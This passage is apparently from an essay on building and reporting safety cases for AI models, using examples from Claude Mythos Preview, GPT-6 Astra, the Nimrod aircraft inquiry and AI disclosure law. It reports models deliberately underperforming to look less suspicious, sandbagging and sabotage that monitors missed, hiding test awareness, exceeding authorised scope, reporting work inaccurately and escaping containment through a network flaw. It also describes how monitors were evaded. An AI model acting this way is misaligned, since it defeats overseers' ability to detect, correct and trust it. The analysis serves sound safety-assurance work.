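An average success rate can understate how well a model could do if it chose when to act. When researchers told Mythos Preview to attempt a side task only if it was confident of staying hidden, it attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The same instruction lowered its success on a second set of tasks, so the SHADE-Arena result may have been chance.

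Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues objected that the model may not have been trying in Google DeepMind's tests, and the same objection applies to these scores. Mythos Preview did worse than Opus 4.6 on two of the tests, which is odd for a more capable model. In one transcript from a different test, it deliberately submitted a weaker result to look less suspicious. Anthropic replies that the model could hardly have planned such well-judged underperformance without leaving a trace in its reasoning. But this reply assumes that the model cannot plan without writing its plans down, which is part of what the inability argument has to establish.

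Anthropic has separate evidence for that assumption. Mythos Preview can solve much longer mathematics problems when it writes out its reasoning than when it does not. Replacing the written reasoning with a paraphrase did not make the answers worse, so the model was probably not hiding information in its choice of words. A model would have little reason to do badly on plain mathematics problems, so this evidence is less open to doubt than the scores for secret-keeping.

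A mistake in training weakens the argument somewhat. In about 8 per cent of reinforcement learning episodes, the software that assigned rewards could see the model's reasoning. A model rewarded in this way might learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of showing what it is doing. Anthropic does not know whether that happened.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness could undermine both halves of the elimination. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29 per cent of transcripts from behavioural testing, tools for reading the model's internal activity showed that it suspected a test but did not write this down. Auditors who read only the model's written reasoning would have missed the suspicion.

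That leaves about 71 per cent of transcripts without signs of suspicion, which is still a large sample but may not be a representative one. Scenarios in which a model could do something catastrophic are hard to stage convincingly, so models may recognise the most important tests most easily.

Anthropic tried to correct for this by suppressing the internal activity associated with being tested, then checking whether the model behaved worse. The model cooperated with harmful instructions slightly more often, but deception and power-seeking changed little. This result is useful evidence against a failure that appears only when the model believes a situation is real. Anthropic concedes it has no direct evidence that the method would reveal such a failure in Mythos Preview, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits.

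Anthropic relies more on records of real work by its own staff, and calls this evidence "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness because real work is not a test. That is slightly too strong, since a model could mistake real work for a test and behave well for that reason. But the records show how the model behaved when its actions had real consequences, which no staged scenario can do.

### Triggers that nobody tried

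Records of real work are also Anthropic's main answer to 2b. The company distinguishes *coherent* misalignment, in which a model pursues bad aims in most situations, from *context-dependent* misalignment, in which it pursues them only in certain situations, as with M's back door. Anthropic considers coherent misalignment more dangerous, because the model could wait for the best opportunities and coordinate its actions over time. Coherent misalignment is also easier for auditors to find, since more situations would reveal it. The company accepts that its audits provide less evidence about narrow failures.

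For those, Anthropic argues that its staff already use the model in the kinds of situation where serious harm could arise. A trigger that never comes up in that work will do no harm there, unless the work changes. This argument is sensible for deciding on internal use, but it replaces N with the narrower claim that the model has no harmful disposition Anthropic's current work would trigger. That claim is much closer to B. The company selling M could not make the same replacement, because its staff's projects are not a sample of its customers' projects.

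In one exercise, an audit missed a narrow failure. Researchers had trained a model to introduce bugs into code, but only after it had worked through several sessions with the same external memory file. They had not trained it to hide the behaviour in other settings.

Anthropic says this result fits its view that audits may miss behaviour that is rare or absent in tests and internal use. It also says its deployment monitoring catches the harmful behaviour itself, and its training monitors flag the data used to create the model. The reply is fair, but it relies more on the monitors and less on the audit. It also relies on the company noticing when a new tool, such as a shared memory file, changes how staff use the model.

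Anthropic notes that its audits had succeeded in all earlier exercises, but only one of those involved a model that researchers had tried hard to make difficult to catch. The record includes the game with the concealed objective, the automated agent that caught 7 of 10 planted behaviours and the three overt saboteurs. In a further exercise, the automated audit correctly rated four subtly misaligned models worse than their unaltered counterparts, but Mythos Preview has no such counterpart for comparison. A short manual review found deception in all four altered models, but also some concerning behaviour in their counterparts.

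Counting the individual models and planted behaviours gives 15 successes in 19, or 79 per cent. That figure would be misleading as the detection rate for N, because most of the successes involved failures that showed up readily in conversation. The newest model, which misbehaved only after a particular sequence of events, is the closest to M's back door, and the only attempt to detect its failure was unsuccessful. A single miss is compatible with almost any detection rate, so the rate for failures of this kind is practically unknown.

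### What the conclusion rests on

Because the audit provides little evidence about narrow failures, the "moderate confidence" depends heavily on Anthropic's moderately strong prior expectation that its training would not produce a model with coherent bad aims. Earlier models made in similar ways had shown no sign of such aims, and researchers had found that small changes to the usual training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic gives both points less weight than before, because Mythos Preview is a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models were on theirs, and the research used weaker models.

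Anthropic's monitoring of the training itself provides some further evidence. Anthropic tested a key part of this monitoring on datasets that other researchers had used to produce misaligned models, and it flagged all of them. It also caught about 90 per cent of a set of realistic reward hacks. When Mythos Preview could rewrite the hacks repeatedly and see the monitor's reasoning, about 40 per cent of them fell below the threshold for a serious warning. Anthropic regards that test as unrealistically hard because it does not train its models against these monitors. But these results concern known kinds of bad data. A model can also pick up a bad disposition from examples that each look harmless, and Anthropic says that monitoring the later training data would not detect this.

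So "moderate confidence" seems a reasonable description of the evidence on coherent misalignment. The evidence adds little to the prior on misbehavior that only a narrow trigger outside present use would set off.

### Not attempting harm, or not succeeding

Anthropic's overall rating depends on more than N. To cause harm, Mythos Preview must both attempt something harmful and succeed. The safety argument therefore has the same form as the reactor's, because it is enough that either the model does not attempt the harm or monitoring and security stop it.

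Anthropic applies this to six pathways to harm and rates each mitigating factor as weak or moderate. The table simplifies these ratings by showing only the strongest factor other than the model's lack of propensity.

| Pathway | Likely lack of propensity | Strongest other factor |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, a little at a time | Moderate | Moderate: staff check the work |
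| Undermining particular safety research | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring |
| Putting back doors into code to help later models | Moderate | Moderate: monitoring and other security |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Weak |
| Escaping and operating independently | Moderate | Moderate: limited stakes |
| Running unauthorised copies inside the company | Weak for starting this, moderate for using it to do harm | Weak |

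Overall safety requires at least one protection to work on each of the six pathways, so Anthropic's argument is an "and" of six "or"s. On two of the pathways, every protection except the model's propensities is weak, so the argument there depends almost entirely on something like N.

The two kinds of protection also share a premise. Anthropic argues that the model could not have concealed bad aims during the assessment because it is poor at acting covertly, and expects its monitors to catch harmful actions for largely the same reason. Suppose that each argument has a 10 per cent chance of failing, and that half of this comes from the chance that the model is better at hiding than it seemed. If that would defeat both arguments, they fail together about 5.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. Harm would still require the model to have a harmful disposition,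 but the second protection adds much less than it appears to.

One supporting calculation does not establish what Anthropic draws from it. The company argues that a model which attacked at all would probably attack more than once, giving the monitors another chance. Suppose the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with an independent probability p. It is most likely to attack exactly once if p = 1/n, and when n is large this gives

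P(no attack) ≈ 0.37, P(exactly one) ≈ 0.37, P(two or more) ≈ 0.26.

Anthropic correctly says that the model will probably attack either never or at least twice, since those chances add up to 0.63. But more than half of that 0.63 is the chance that it never attacks. Among models that do attack, about 58 per cent (0.37/0.63) attack exactly once. Anthropic's argument would hold at a higher rate. With an average of three attacks, only about 16 per cent of the models that attacked would do so only once. A narrow trigger like M's makes a low rate more likely, and then the monitors may get only one chance.

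Anthropic also let someone from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in its monitoring. The best human-devised attack strategy evaded the monitor almost every time. The company doubts that Mythos Preview could find such a strategy without inside knowledge and repeated attempts, and it says that its protection depends partly on the model not knowing the monitor's weaknesses.

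In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary in the system card (a published account of a model's tests) for its next models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It changed the description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the main text. Readers could not tell from the words alone how large a difference in risk the correction represented.

### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, which means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) nevertheless describes it as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. After the Hugging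 Face attack, OpenAI also wrote a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that, without the product's safeguards, Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none.

Both results support B, though a score of zero should be reported with the number of attempts. A model that exceeded its target in none of 100 attempts might still do so about 3 per cent of the time.

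Astra did less well in other tests. Thanh Niên's *OpenAI hủy công bố mô hình AI vì lo ngại an toàn* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra straying from safety rules more often than Sol and the older GPT-5.5. Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* adds that, in simulations, Astra carried out cyberattacks on its own initiative far more often than those two models. These findings do not contradict OpenAI's, because the tests differ. But B covers the conditions tested "and others like them", and the results suggest that OpenAI's scope test and the institute's simulations were too different for one to predict the other.

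At the same time, OpenAI lost some of its evidence for N. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than Sol had, and it is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, so it thinks the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

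OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on alignment and monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The Stack quotes the card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning. Transformer quotes a passage in which OpenAI says that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". OpenAI warns in the card that a misaligned model could therefore mislead the company about monitorability. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already underperforming on safety tasks it did not like.

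OpenAI points out that its worst findings come from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. These findings show Astra's abilities rather than its tendencies, which is a good reason not to treat them as evidence that N is false. But they also show that reading Astra's reasoning would be a poor way to search for hidden failures if the model tried to avoid detection.

The loss also affects the evidence for B. Write r for the rate at which a model misbehaves and m for the share of misbehaviour that the monitor notices. Then

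flags per task = r × m.

The monitor flagged Astra about half as often as Sol. If it detected the same share of misbehaviour in both models, Astra misbehaved half as often. If the share it detected in Astra was only 80 per cent of the share it detected in Sol, Astra misbehaved 62.5 per cent as often. If the share was half of Sol's, there was no improvement. How much such a difference in detection matters depends on how far the flags relied on the model's written reasoning. A test of whether an agent left its authorised target can rely on the agent's actions.

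A trade of this kind can raise or lower the doubt about the joint claim. Suppose a new version of M behaves better than the last, and the doubt about B falls from 5 to 1 per cent. But it is also harder to audit, and the doubt about N rises from 1 to 2.6 per cent, as it would if an audit's detection rate fell from 80 to 50 per cent. Adding the two doubts gives a joint doubt of at most 6 per cent for the old version and 3.6 for the new one, so the company is better off. If the doubt about B had started at 1 per cent and fallen to 0.2, the total would have risen from 2 to 2.8 per cent. The better a model already behaves, the less a further improvement in B can make up for weaker evidence for N.

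OpenAI regards alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional one. It monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. As in Anthropic's case, though, monitoring also provides evidence during testing that the model has no hidden failure, and it is meant to stop a failure from doing harm during use. Both functions are less dependable when the model's reasoning is harder to monitor. OpenAI accepts that it needs auditing techniques that do not rely on reading that reasoning.

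### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed that a developer should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Under the guidelines, the developer has to show that training does not reward bad behaviour, that the model cannot escape its training environment, and that monitors will catch it if it misbehaves. Several details address weaknesses in the evidence for N. As The Indian Express reports, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested and set limits beyond which a run cannot continue. They should also keep a model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, which would prevent the mistake that affected 8 per cent of Anthropic's training episodes.

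OpenAI recommends training safeguards, containment and monitoring, so a developer that follows the guidelines needs all three. But any one of them may be enough to prevent or limit a particular harm. A misaligned model does no damage outside if containment holds, and an escape may do little damage if a monitor detects it quickly. In November, OpenAI similarly described its protections as layers that compensate for one another, and said that it judges at each stage whether the combination is sufficient.

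Some of the layers are themselves conjunctions. Monitoring prevents harm only if the monitor notices the problem, the alarm leads to action and the action comes in time. The September guidelines therefore say that a run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within a set time, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. Noticing the problem is still the hardest condition to secure, and fast shutdown does not help if nobody sees a reason to use it. As OpenAI says, effective monitoring depends on how monitorable the model is.

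Containment has failed in practice. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in a network's configuration to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had already concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on containment alone.

The evidence for containment can also depend on N. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. If the models fail, the barriers are probably sound, provided the models were trying. Models with a hidden disposition to help later models escape might report fewer weaknesses than they found. Anthropic attaches the same proviso when it uses Mythos Preview to look for flaws in its own barriers. A safety case that uses containment as an alternative to N should therefore include some tests by people,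 or by models that the developer has other reasons to trust.

The alternatives also change as a model approaches release. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment and monitoring, but once a model works for staff or customers, it needs access to their files and often to the internet. Suppose that alignment and monitoring each have a 10 per cent chance of failing, containment has a 1 per cent chance, and the three are independent. All three would fail together one time in 10,000, but without containment, the other two would fail together one time in 100. So a safety case good enough for training may be far too weak for release, even if the model hasn't changed.

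### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but dropped the plan at the end of September. According to Thanh Niên, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was better in some respects but did not stay sufficiently within its authorised scope or report its work accurately enough to users. In November, OpenAI cited the model as an example of one it had held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

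Both shortcomings concern B, since testers could observe them. Inaccurate reports also bear on N, because a developer that cannot trust a model's account of its work has one less way to notice that something is wrong. OpenAI did not need to settle N to decide, because if B is false, the joint claim is false whether or not there are hidden failures.

A failure of B stops a release because somebody sees it, but a hidden failure gives no such warning. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that the company acts on bad test results, but we cannot infer from it what the company would do with a model that passed its behavioural tests and had become too hard to monitor. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, about seven weeks after that decision.

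OpenAI's leaders have proposed a rule for that second situation. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set level of capability. At the first level, the test would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became far more capable than people can understand. Under their rule, good behaviour could not make up for poor monitorability, as it can when the two are alternative layers of protection. They leave open how the rule would be enforced, and outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its preferred measure of capability.

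## How the cases compare, and how to structure and report a joint claim

Every case so far contains a part that is harder to establish than the rest. The reasons differ, and so do the remedies.

| Case | Why the hard part is hard | Would more work of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| "M has failure f, and nobody knows it" | Logic: learning the first half makes the second false | No, though an outsider can know the same thing about the developer |
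| A safety case with 100 claims | Accumulated doubt | Yes, but a typical claim would need a probability above 99.95 per cent |
| The painted mule, and M's ordinary tests | The evidence fits both hypotheses | No: N stays at about 0.95 however many tests M passes |
| Reactor protection | Cost of testing | Yes, but a claim ten times stronger takes ten times as many tests |
| Cryptographic backdoors | Concealment by whoever built the model | No, if examiners see only inputs and outputs |
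| Models with planted failures | Concealment, and the cost of building the models | Yes for failures like the planted ones, hardly at all for others |
| Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro | The evidence fits both hypotheses (unable, or not trying) | No, but training the model on the tasks would |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Possible concealment, and triggers that nobody tried | A little, since more internal use covers more triggers |
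| GPT-6 Astra | Possible concealment, in reasoning that is harder to monitor | Little, until OpenAI has audits that do not rely on the reasoning |

A larger budget fully solves the problem only for the hundred claims and the reactor, where the cost rises steeply. It partly solves the problem for planted failures. In the other cases, a developer could double its effort and learn very little.

M faces every kind of difficulty in the table except the logical one. Before paying for more work on N, the company should therefore estimate and record the probability of a clean result if N were true and if N were false. For M's ordinary tests, these probabilities are nearly equal, so a clean result should barely change the company's confidence in N. For an audit that finds 61 per cent of hidden failures and never raises a false alarm, the probabilities are 1 and 0.39. The company should redo this estimate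 after each audit, because repeating the same audit provides less new evidence.

### Five ways to treat N

The company also has to decide what its safety case will say about N. It has five options, and they all cost something.

The company can try to *establish* N. To bring the chance of a hidden failure below one in 1,000, it would have to plant 163 failures and its auditors would have to find them all. In the sandbagging game, auditing five models took 240 person-hours, or 48 per model. At that pace, 163 models would take one person about four and a half years, not counting the work of building them, and the company could not retrain M in the meantime. Establishing N makes sense for a controller with eight settings, or for a system that will run unchanged for decades and could kill people, but not for a product that the company updates every few weeks.

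It can *narrow* N to named kinds of failure. Suppose that, of the 5.2 per cent doubt about N that remained after M's ordinary tests, 4 percentage points concern kinds of failure that the company's auditors have practised on, such as back doors triggered by a software library, and that 1.2 concern kinds that nobody has thought to plant. The auditors' detection rate of at least 61 per cent, from nine planted failures found out of ten, applies only to the practised kinds. If the audit of M finds nothing, the doubt about the narrower claim is

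(4 × 0.39) / (94.8 + 4 × 0.39 + 1.2) ≈ 1.6 per cent,

while the doubt about N itself is

(4 × 0.39 + 1.2) / (94.8 + 4 × 0.39 + 1.2) ≈ 2.8 per cent.

The narrower claim has better support only because it covers less, and narrowing the claim does not make M any safer. A narrower claim suits customers who worry about particular harms, provided that the safety case lists what the claim leaves out next to the claim itself.

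*Replacing* N with a claim of inability takes less work, but that claim doesn't cover failures whose triggers nobody tried, and it stops being valid when the model improves. This approach suits weak models with simple jobs, but M is too capable for it.

The company can also make N *one of several alternatives*, as the reactor's engineers did with their simple second channel. The top claim becomes "M has no hidden failure, or the monitor blocks the harm". Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance of some mistake that defeats both, such as a misunderstanding of what M's commands can do. If there is no such mistake, the doubts are 2.8 per cent for N and 1 per cent for the monitor, and they are independent. The total doubt is then

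0.005 + 0.995 × 0.028 × 0.01 ≈ 0.53 per cent.

Nearly all of this comes from the shared mistake, so the engineers should spend their time looking for what M and the monitor have in common. This option works for harms that a simple, separate mechanism can detect.

Finally, the company can *leave N open and limit deployment*. If a hidden failure could cost a customer $10 million, a 2.8 per cent chance of one means an expected loss of $280,000, assuming the trigger turns up. If M works only on a copy of the code, and a person reviews the changes before they go live, the worst loss might be $100,000 and the expected loss $2,800. But customers who wanted M to work unsupervised overnight can't have that. Companies also tend to loosen limits after a while without failures, although that record is evidence only about use under those limits. This option suits new models and reversible harms.

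No single option suits everything M might do, so the company would probably treat each harm separately.

| Harm | Treatment of N | What the safety case claims |
|---|---|---|
| M sends a customer's files to an outside address | Alternatives | M has no disposition to do this, or the network block works |
| M deletes or corrupts files | Leave open, limit use | M works on a copy, and the customer can restore the original |
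| M writes a back door into a customer's code | Narrow, and limit use | M has no back-door disposition of the named kinds, and does not work on payment or login code |
| M does poor work on purpose when it checks other AI models | Leave open, limit use | The company does not let M do this work |

The safety case still needs all four claims to hold, so 1 per cent doubt about each could add up to 4 per cent doubt about the case.

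### The Nimrod safety case

Leaving N open is honest only if readers can see that it is open. The people responsible for a British military safety case lost track of its open items, with fatal consequences.

On 2 September 2006 the RAF reconnaissance aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

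Haddon-Cave (2017) told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, took four years to produce the aircraft's safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds for it. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods had no part in writing it, and very few of them knew it existed. BAE Systems handed it over as "completed", and the customer signed it off during a PowerPoint session. But BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Depending on how far these groups overlap, between 40 and 70 per cent of the hazards still needed work. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had dealt with properly.

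This was not a hidden failure in the sense of N, because Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the danger of fuel near a hot pipe was obvious to anyone who looked. The people responsible for the safety case needed to finish the list, or at least notice that it was unfinished, and they could have done so without a better search method.

Part of the reason they didn't, according to the summary, was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was evidence of how the aircraft had behaved under past conditions, but people treated it as evidence that there were no hidden faults. By the reactor engineers' formula, an observer who knew only that a certain kind of accident hadn't happened in 30 years would still put the probability of one in the next year at 1/31, or about 3 per cent. Even that figure is too low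 for an ageing aircraft that the RAF was using more heavily than before.

In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures, and apologised for them. According to the Ministry of Defence, the Haddon-Cave review also led to an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority.

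Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". He agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two safety researchers at York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". A new name would probably not have saved XV230, because people can sign off an unfinished risk case just as easily. But the change of claim matters for M, because a reader told that "the risks are controlled" can ask which risks, and the answer is a list that gives the status of each one.

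Haddon-Cave also repeats Kelly's warning about authors who claim to have acceptably mitigated all identified hazards when the real argument is less straightforward. Even when true, such a claim covers only the hazards on the list. If M's list had one entry and the company had dealt with it, the company could truthfully make the claim, but a customer would learn nothing about N.

### What a developer may assert

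Suppose the company's chief executive wants to tell customers, "M has no hidden failure." Timothy Williamson and other philosophers hold that people should assert only what they know. This rule explains why listeners can answer a statement with "How do you know?", and why it sounds wrong to say "M has no hidden failure, but we don't know that." It also explains why someone with a lottery ticket shouldn't assert that it will lose, however likely that is.

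The company does not know N, so under this rule the executive may assert neither N nor the joint claim. She may say that M completed 5,200 test tasks and that the graders flagged nothing. Critics find the rule too strict because a speaker who has excellent evidence but happens to be wrong breaks it, even though nobody would blame her.

Kaas and Habli use a different standard, the maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice said people expect one another to follow in a cooperative conversation. Speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity). They should say nothing they believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for (quality). They should be relevant (relation), and they should be clear, brief and orderly (manner). An honest mistake made on good evidence breaks none of these maxims.

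In another way, though, Grice asks for more than the knowledge rule does. Suppose a bank asks whether M might put a back door into its payment system, and the company replies that M passed all 5,200 tests. The company knows this is true, so the reply satisfies the knowledge rule. But the bank will assume the reply is relevant and conclude the tests covered such back doors. If they did not, the company has misled the bank without saying anything false. To be cooperative, the company would have to add that no test involved the bank's payment library.

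Kaas and Habli give an example of this kind of candour. In an imagined conversation about the system that predicts when patients can come off a ventilator, a regulator asks whether a version trained without data on ethnicity, gender and age would perform differently. The developer admits that it has not trained one, but says it has reason to believe that leaving out those data would not reduce the risk of bias. Kaas and Habli also point out that different listeners need different explanations. A fellow developer may understand an accuracy score of 0.94 at once, while a doctor may need to hear what the score measures and how it relates to safety.

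Their account has a weakness when it comes to N. They judge an exchange by how efficiently it persuades the listener of a safety claim, and they assume the claim is true, but the bank wants to find out whether N is true. In another of their examples, a patient asks how the doctor can be sure the system will be right, and the doctor says that there are always risks but that she is confident. Kaas and Habli consider this a good answer for a patient without technical training, but someone deciding whether to rely on the system might prefer to hear how often it is wrong.

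That is the main objection to both standards. Suppose the bank would gain $200,000 a year from letting M work overnight, and a hidden failure would cost it $20 million in the first year. The arrangement pays only if the chance of a hidden failure is below 1 per cent. Neither "M has no hidden failure" nor "We do not know whether M has a hidden failure" helps the bank decide. The second is equally true whether the chance is 0.5 per cent or 30 per cent. A probability is more useful to a decision-maker, as long as it is *calibrated*, meaning that of the claims to which the forecaster gives 97 per cent, about 97 in 100 turn out to be true.

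The objection is right about what the bank needs, but the company can't check its calibration every morning as a weather forecaster can. It may never learn whether N was true of M, and it will build too few models to measure its calibration well. It can, however, ask its auditors how likely each practice model is to have a planted failure, and score their answers after revealing which ones do. The auditors in the sandbagging game, who were confident that the one model fit to deploy was a sandbagger, would have scored badly.

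The company also has to justify any probability it asserts. It knows that its auditors found nine of ten planted failures, and what follows from this if M had a 5.2 per cent chance of a hidden failure before the audit. But it does not know that 5.2 per cent was the right starting figure. If the right figure was 20 per cent, divided between practised and other kinds of failure in the same proportion, the doubt about N after a clean audit is 11.7 per cent instead of 2.8 per cent. The company should therefore publish the starting figure with the result, so that a sceptical customer can substitute her own. It can then give the bank what it needs without asserting N.

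### Legal duties in California and Europe

Developers also have legal reasons to be careful about what they say. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most capable AI models, forbids their developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models or about how they manage it. It also forbids large developers to mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety framework. Both rules are in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

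The rule covers N only in part. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in certain ways, which a California State Assembly analysis says include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. A back door in one shop's website would fall far short of this definition, but the same back door in thousands of payment systems might meet it.

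The good-faith exemption brings the law closer to Grice than to the knowledge rule. Suppose the company's auditors found all 163 planted failures, and the company then denied that M had a catastrophic hidden failure. If the denial turned out to be wrong, the company could probably rely on the exemption. Its defence would be much weaker if its only evidence was a set of tests that catch 2 per cent of hidden failures. The law also covers misleading statements, so a true but irrelevant answer like the one to the bank could break the law too if it concerned a catastrophic risk.

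California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results before or when they release a new frontier model, and to say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as secrecy permits. Smaller frontier developers have to publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objects that the safest course for a company is now to say nothing about catastrophic risk. Large developers cannot stay silent altogether, but the objection may well hold for their interviews and blog posts, and it has more force for smaller developers.

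The European Union asks for more detail. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can rely on it to comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the obligations would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

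A company that signs the Code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally before release. In the report, the company has to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also describes how it ran and scored its evaluations, and includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant one. It must include any available reports from outside evaluators, or explain why it didn't need any. The company has to update the report if it gives the model new tools or if an incident undermines the justification. For its most capable models, it generally updates the report every six months even if neither happens.

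Several of these requirements bear directly on N. The company must add a safety margin to allow for tests failing to bring out everything the model can do, and for how accurate similar past assessments have been. Authors who know that reviewers found a mistake in every safety case they wrote before would have to take that record into account. The company must also report the limits of each safeguard. The Code gives the example of training on examples of bad behaviour in a way that makes later instances harder to identify. In *Conditional misalignment*, good training data hid failures from the standard tests in the same way.

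The Code is weaker on numbers. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but they can do so with a word such as "moderate". A reader can't add up the doubts behind "moderate" and "low", and so can't work out how strong the joint claim is. The Code also leaves the detection rate out of its list of evaluation details, although it mentions "model organisms" (models that researchers give a particular fault in order to study it) as one way of evaluating a model. The public sees at most a summary, which the company publishes only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce the risk.

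### A specimen report for M

The company could put everything a customer needs on one page. The example below is for an invented version, M 3.2, which the company has barred from working on payment or login code.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| **B**: claim and scope | On work like that of our staff and trial customers in January, M 3.2 misbehaves on fewer than one task in 1,000. |
| B: evidence | We drew 5,200 tasks at random from that work. Graders flagged no misbehaviour. |
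| B: detection rate | The graders noticed 58 of 60 planted cases of misbehaviour. This supports a rate of about 90 per cent or more. |
| B: doubt | 2 per cent: 1 for chance, and 1 as our allowance for customers whose work differs from the sample. |
| B: defeaters | Open: M may have recognised some tasks as tests. Resolved: none of the tasks appears in M's training data. |
| B: date | 2 to 20 February 2027. Void if we change M's weights, tools or memory. |
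| **N**: claim and scope | M 3.2 has no hidden failure of any kind that its permitted uses could trigger. |
| N: evidence | Auditors searched for three weeks and found none. |
| N: detection rate | The same auditors found 9 of 10 planted failures and wrongly flagged none of 10 clean models. This supports a rate of at least 61 per cent for failures like the planted ones. We do not know the rate for other kinds. |
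| N: doubt | 2.8 per cent: 1.6 for kinds of failure that we planted and 1.2 for others. We assumed a 5.2 per cent chance before the audit, which is our judgement. |
| N: defeaters | Open: planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. Open: nobody has tested M with a memory shared between sessions. |
| N: date | 2 to 20 February 2027, on the same version. Void on the same conditions. |
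| **B and N** | Between 95.2 and 97.2 per cent probable, on the figures above. We do not claim to know it. |
| **Outside review** | Two reviewers had 20 working days, M's weights and our audit records, but not the code that assigned rewards in training. We paid them. On 22 March they put the doubt about N at 6 per cent, because they would start from 11 per cent, not 5.2. We publish their report in full. |

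The company ran 5,200 tasks instead of 4,600 because its graders may miss a tenth of any misbehaviour, and nine-tenths of 5,200 is 4,680. The joint claim can be no more probable than N, at 97.2 per cent. The doubts about B and N add up to at most 4.8 per cent, so the joint claim is at least 95.2 per cent probable. A customer who trusts the reviewers' figure for N more than the company's can use the range it gives, 92 to 94 per cent.

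A report should include the outside review because outsiders can know something the company cannot, namely that M has a particular failure of which the company is unaware. Their chance of finding one depends on what they see and for how long. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed on five working days with GPT-6 Astra before release and got four. According to AEF-1, the disclosure standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Financial and personal ties also matter. METR discloses that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people at AI companies, and Accenture, whose evaluators will work inside Anthropic, also has a business deal to promote Anthropic's products. Robin Bloomfield, co-inventor of Assurance 2.0, told NPR that people with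 the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. If so, there is no guarantee of finding reviewers without ties, but a report can disclose whatever ties the reviewers have.

Now compare a version that a marketing department might prefer:

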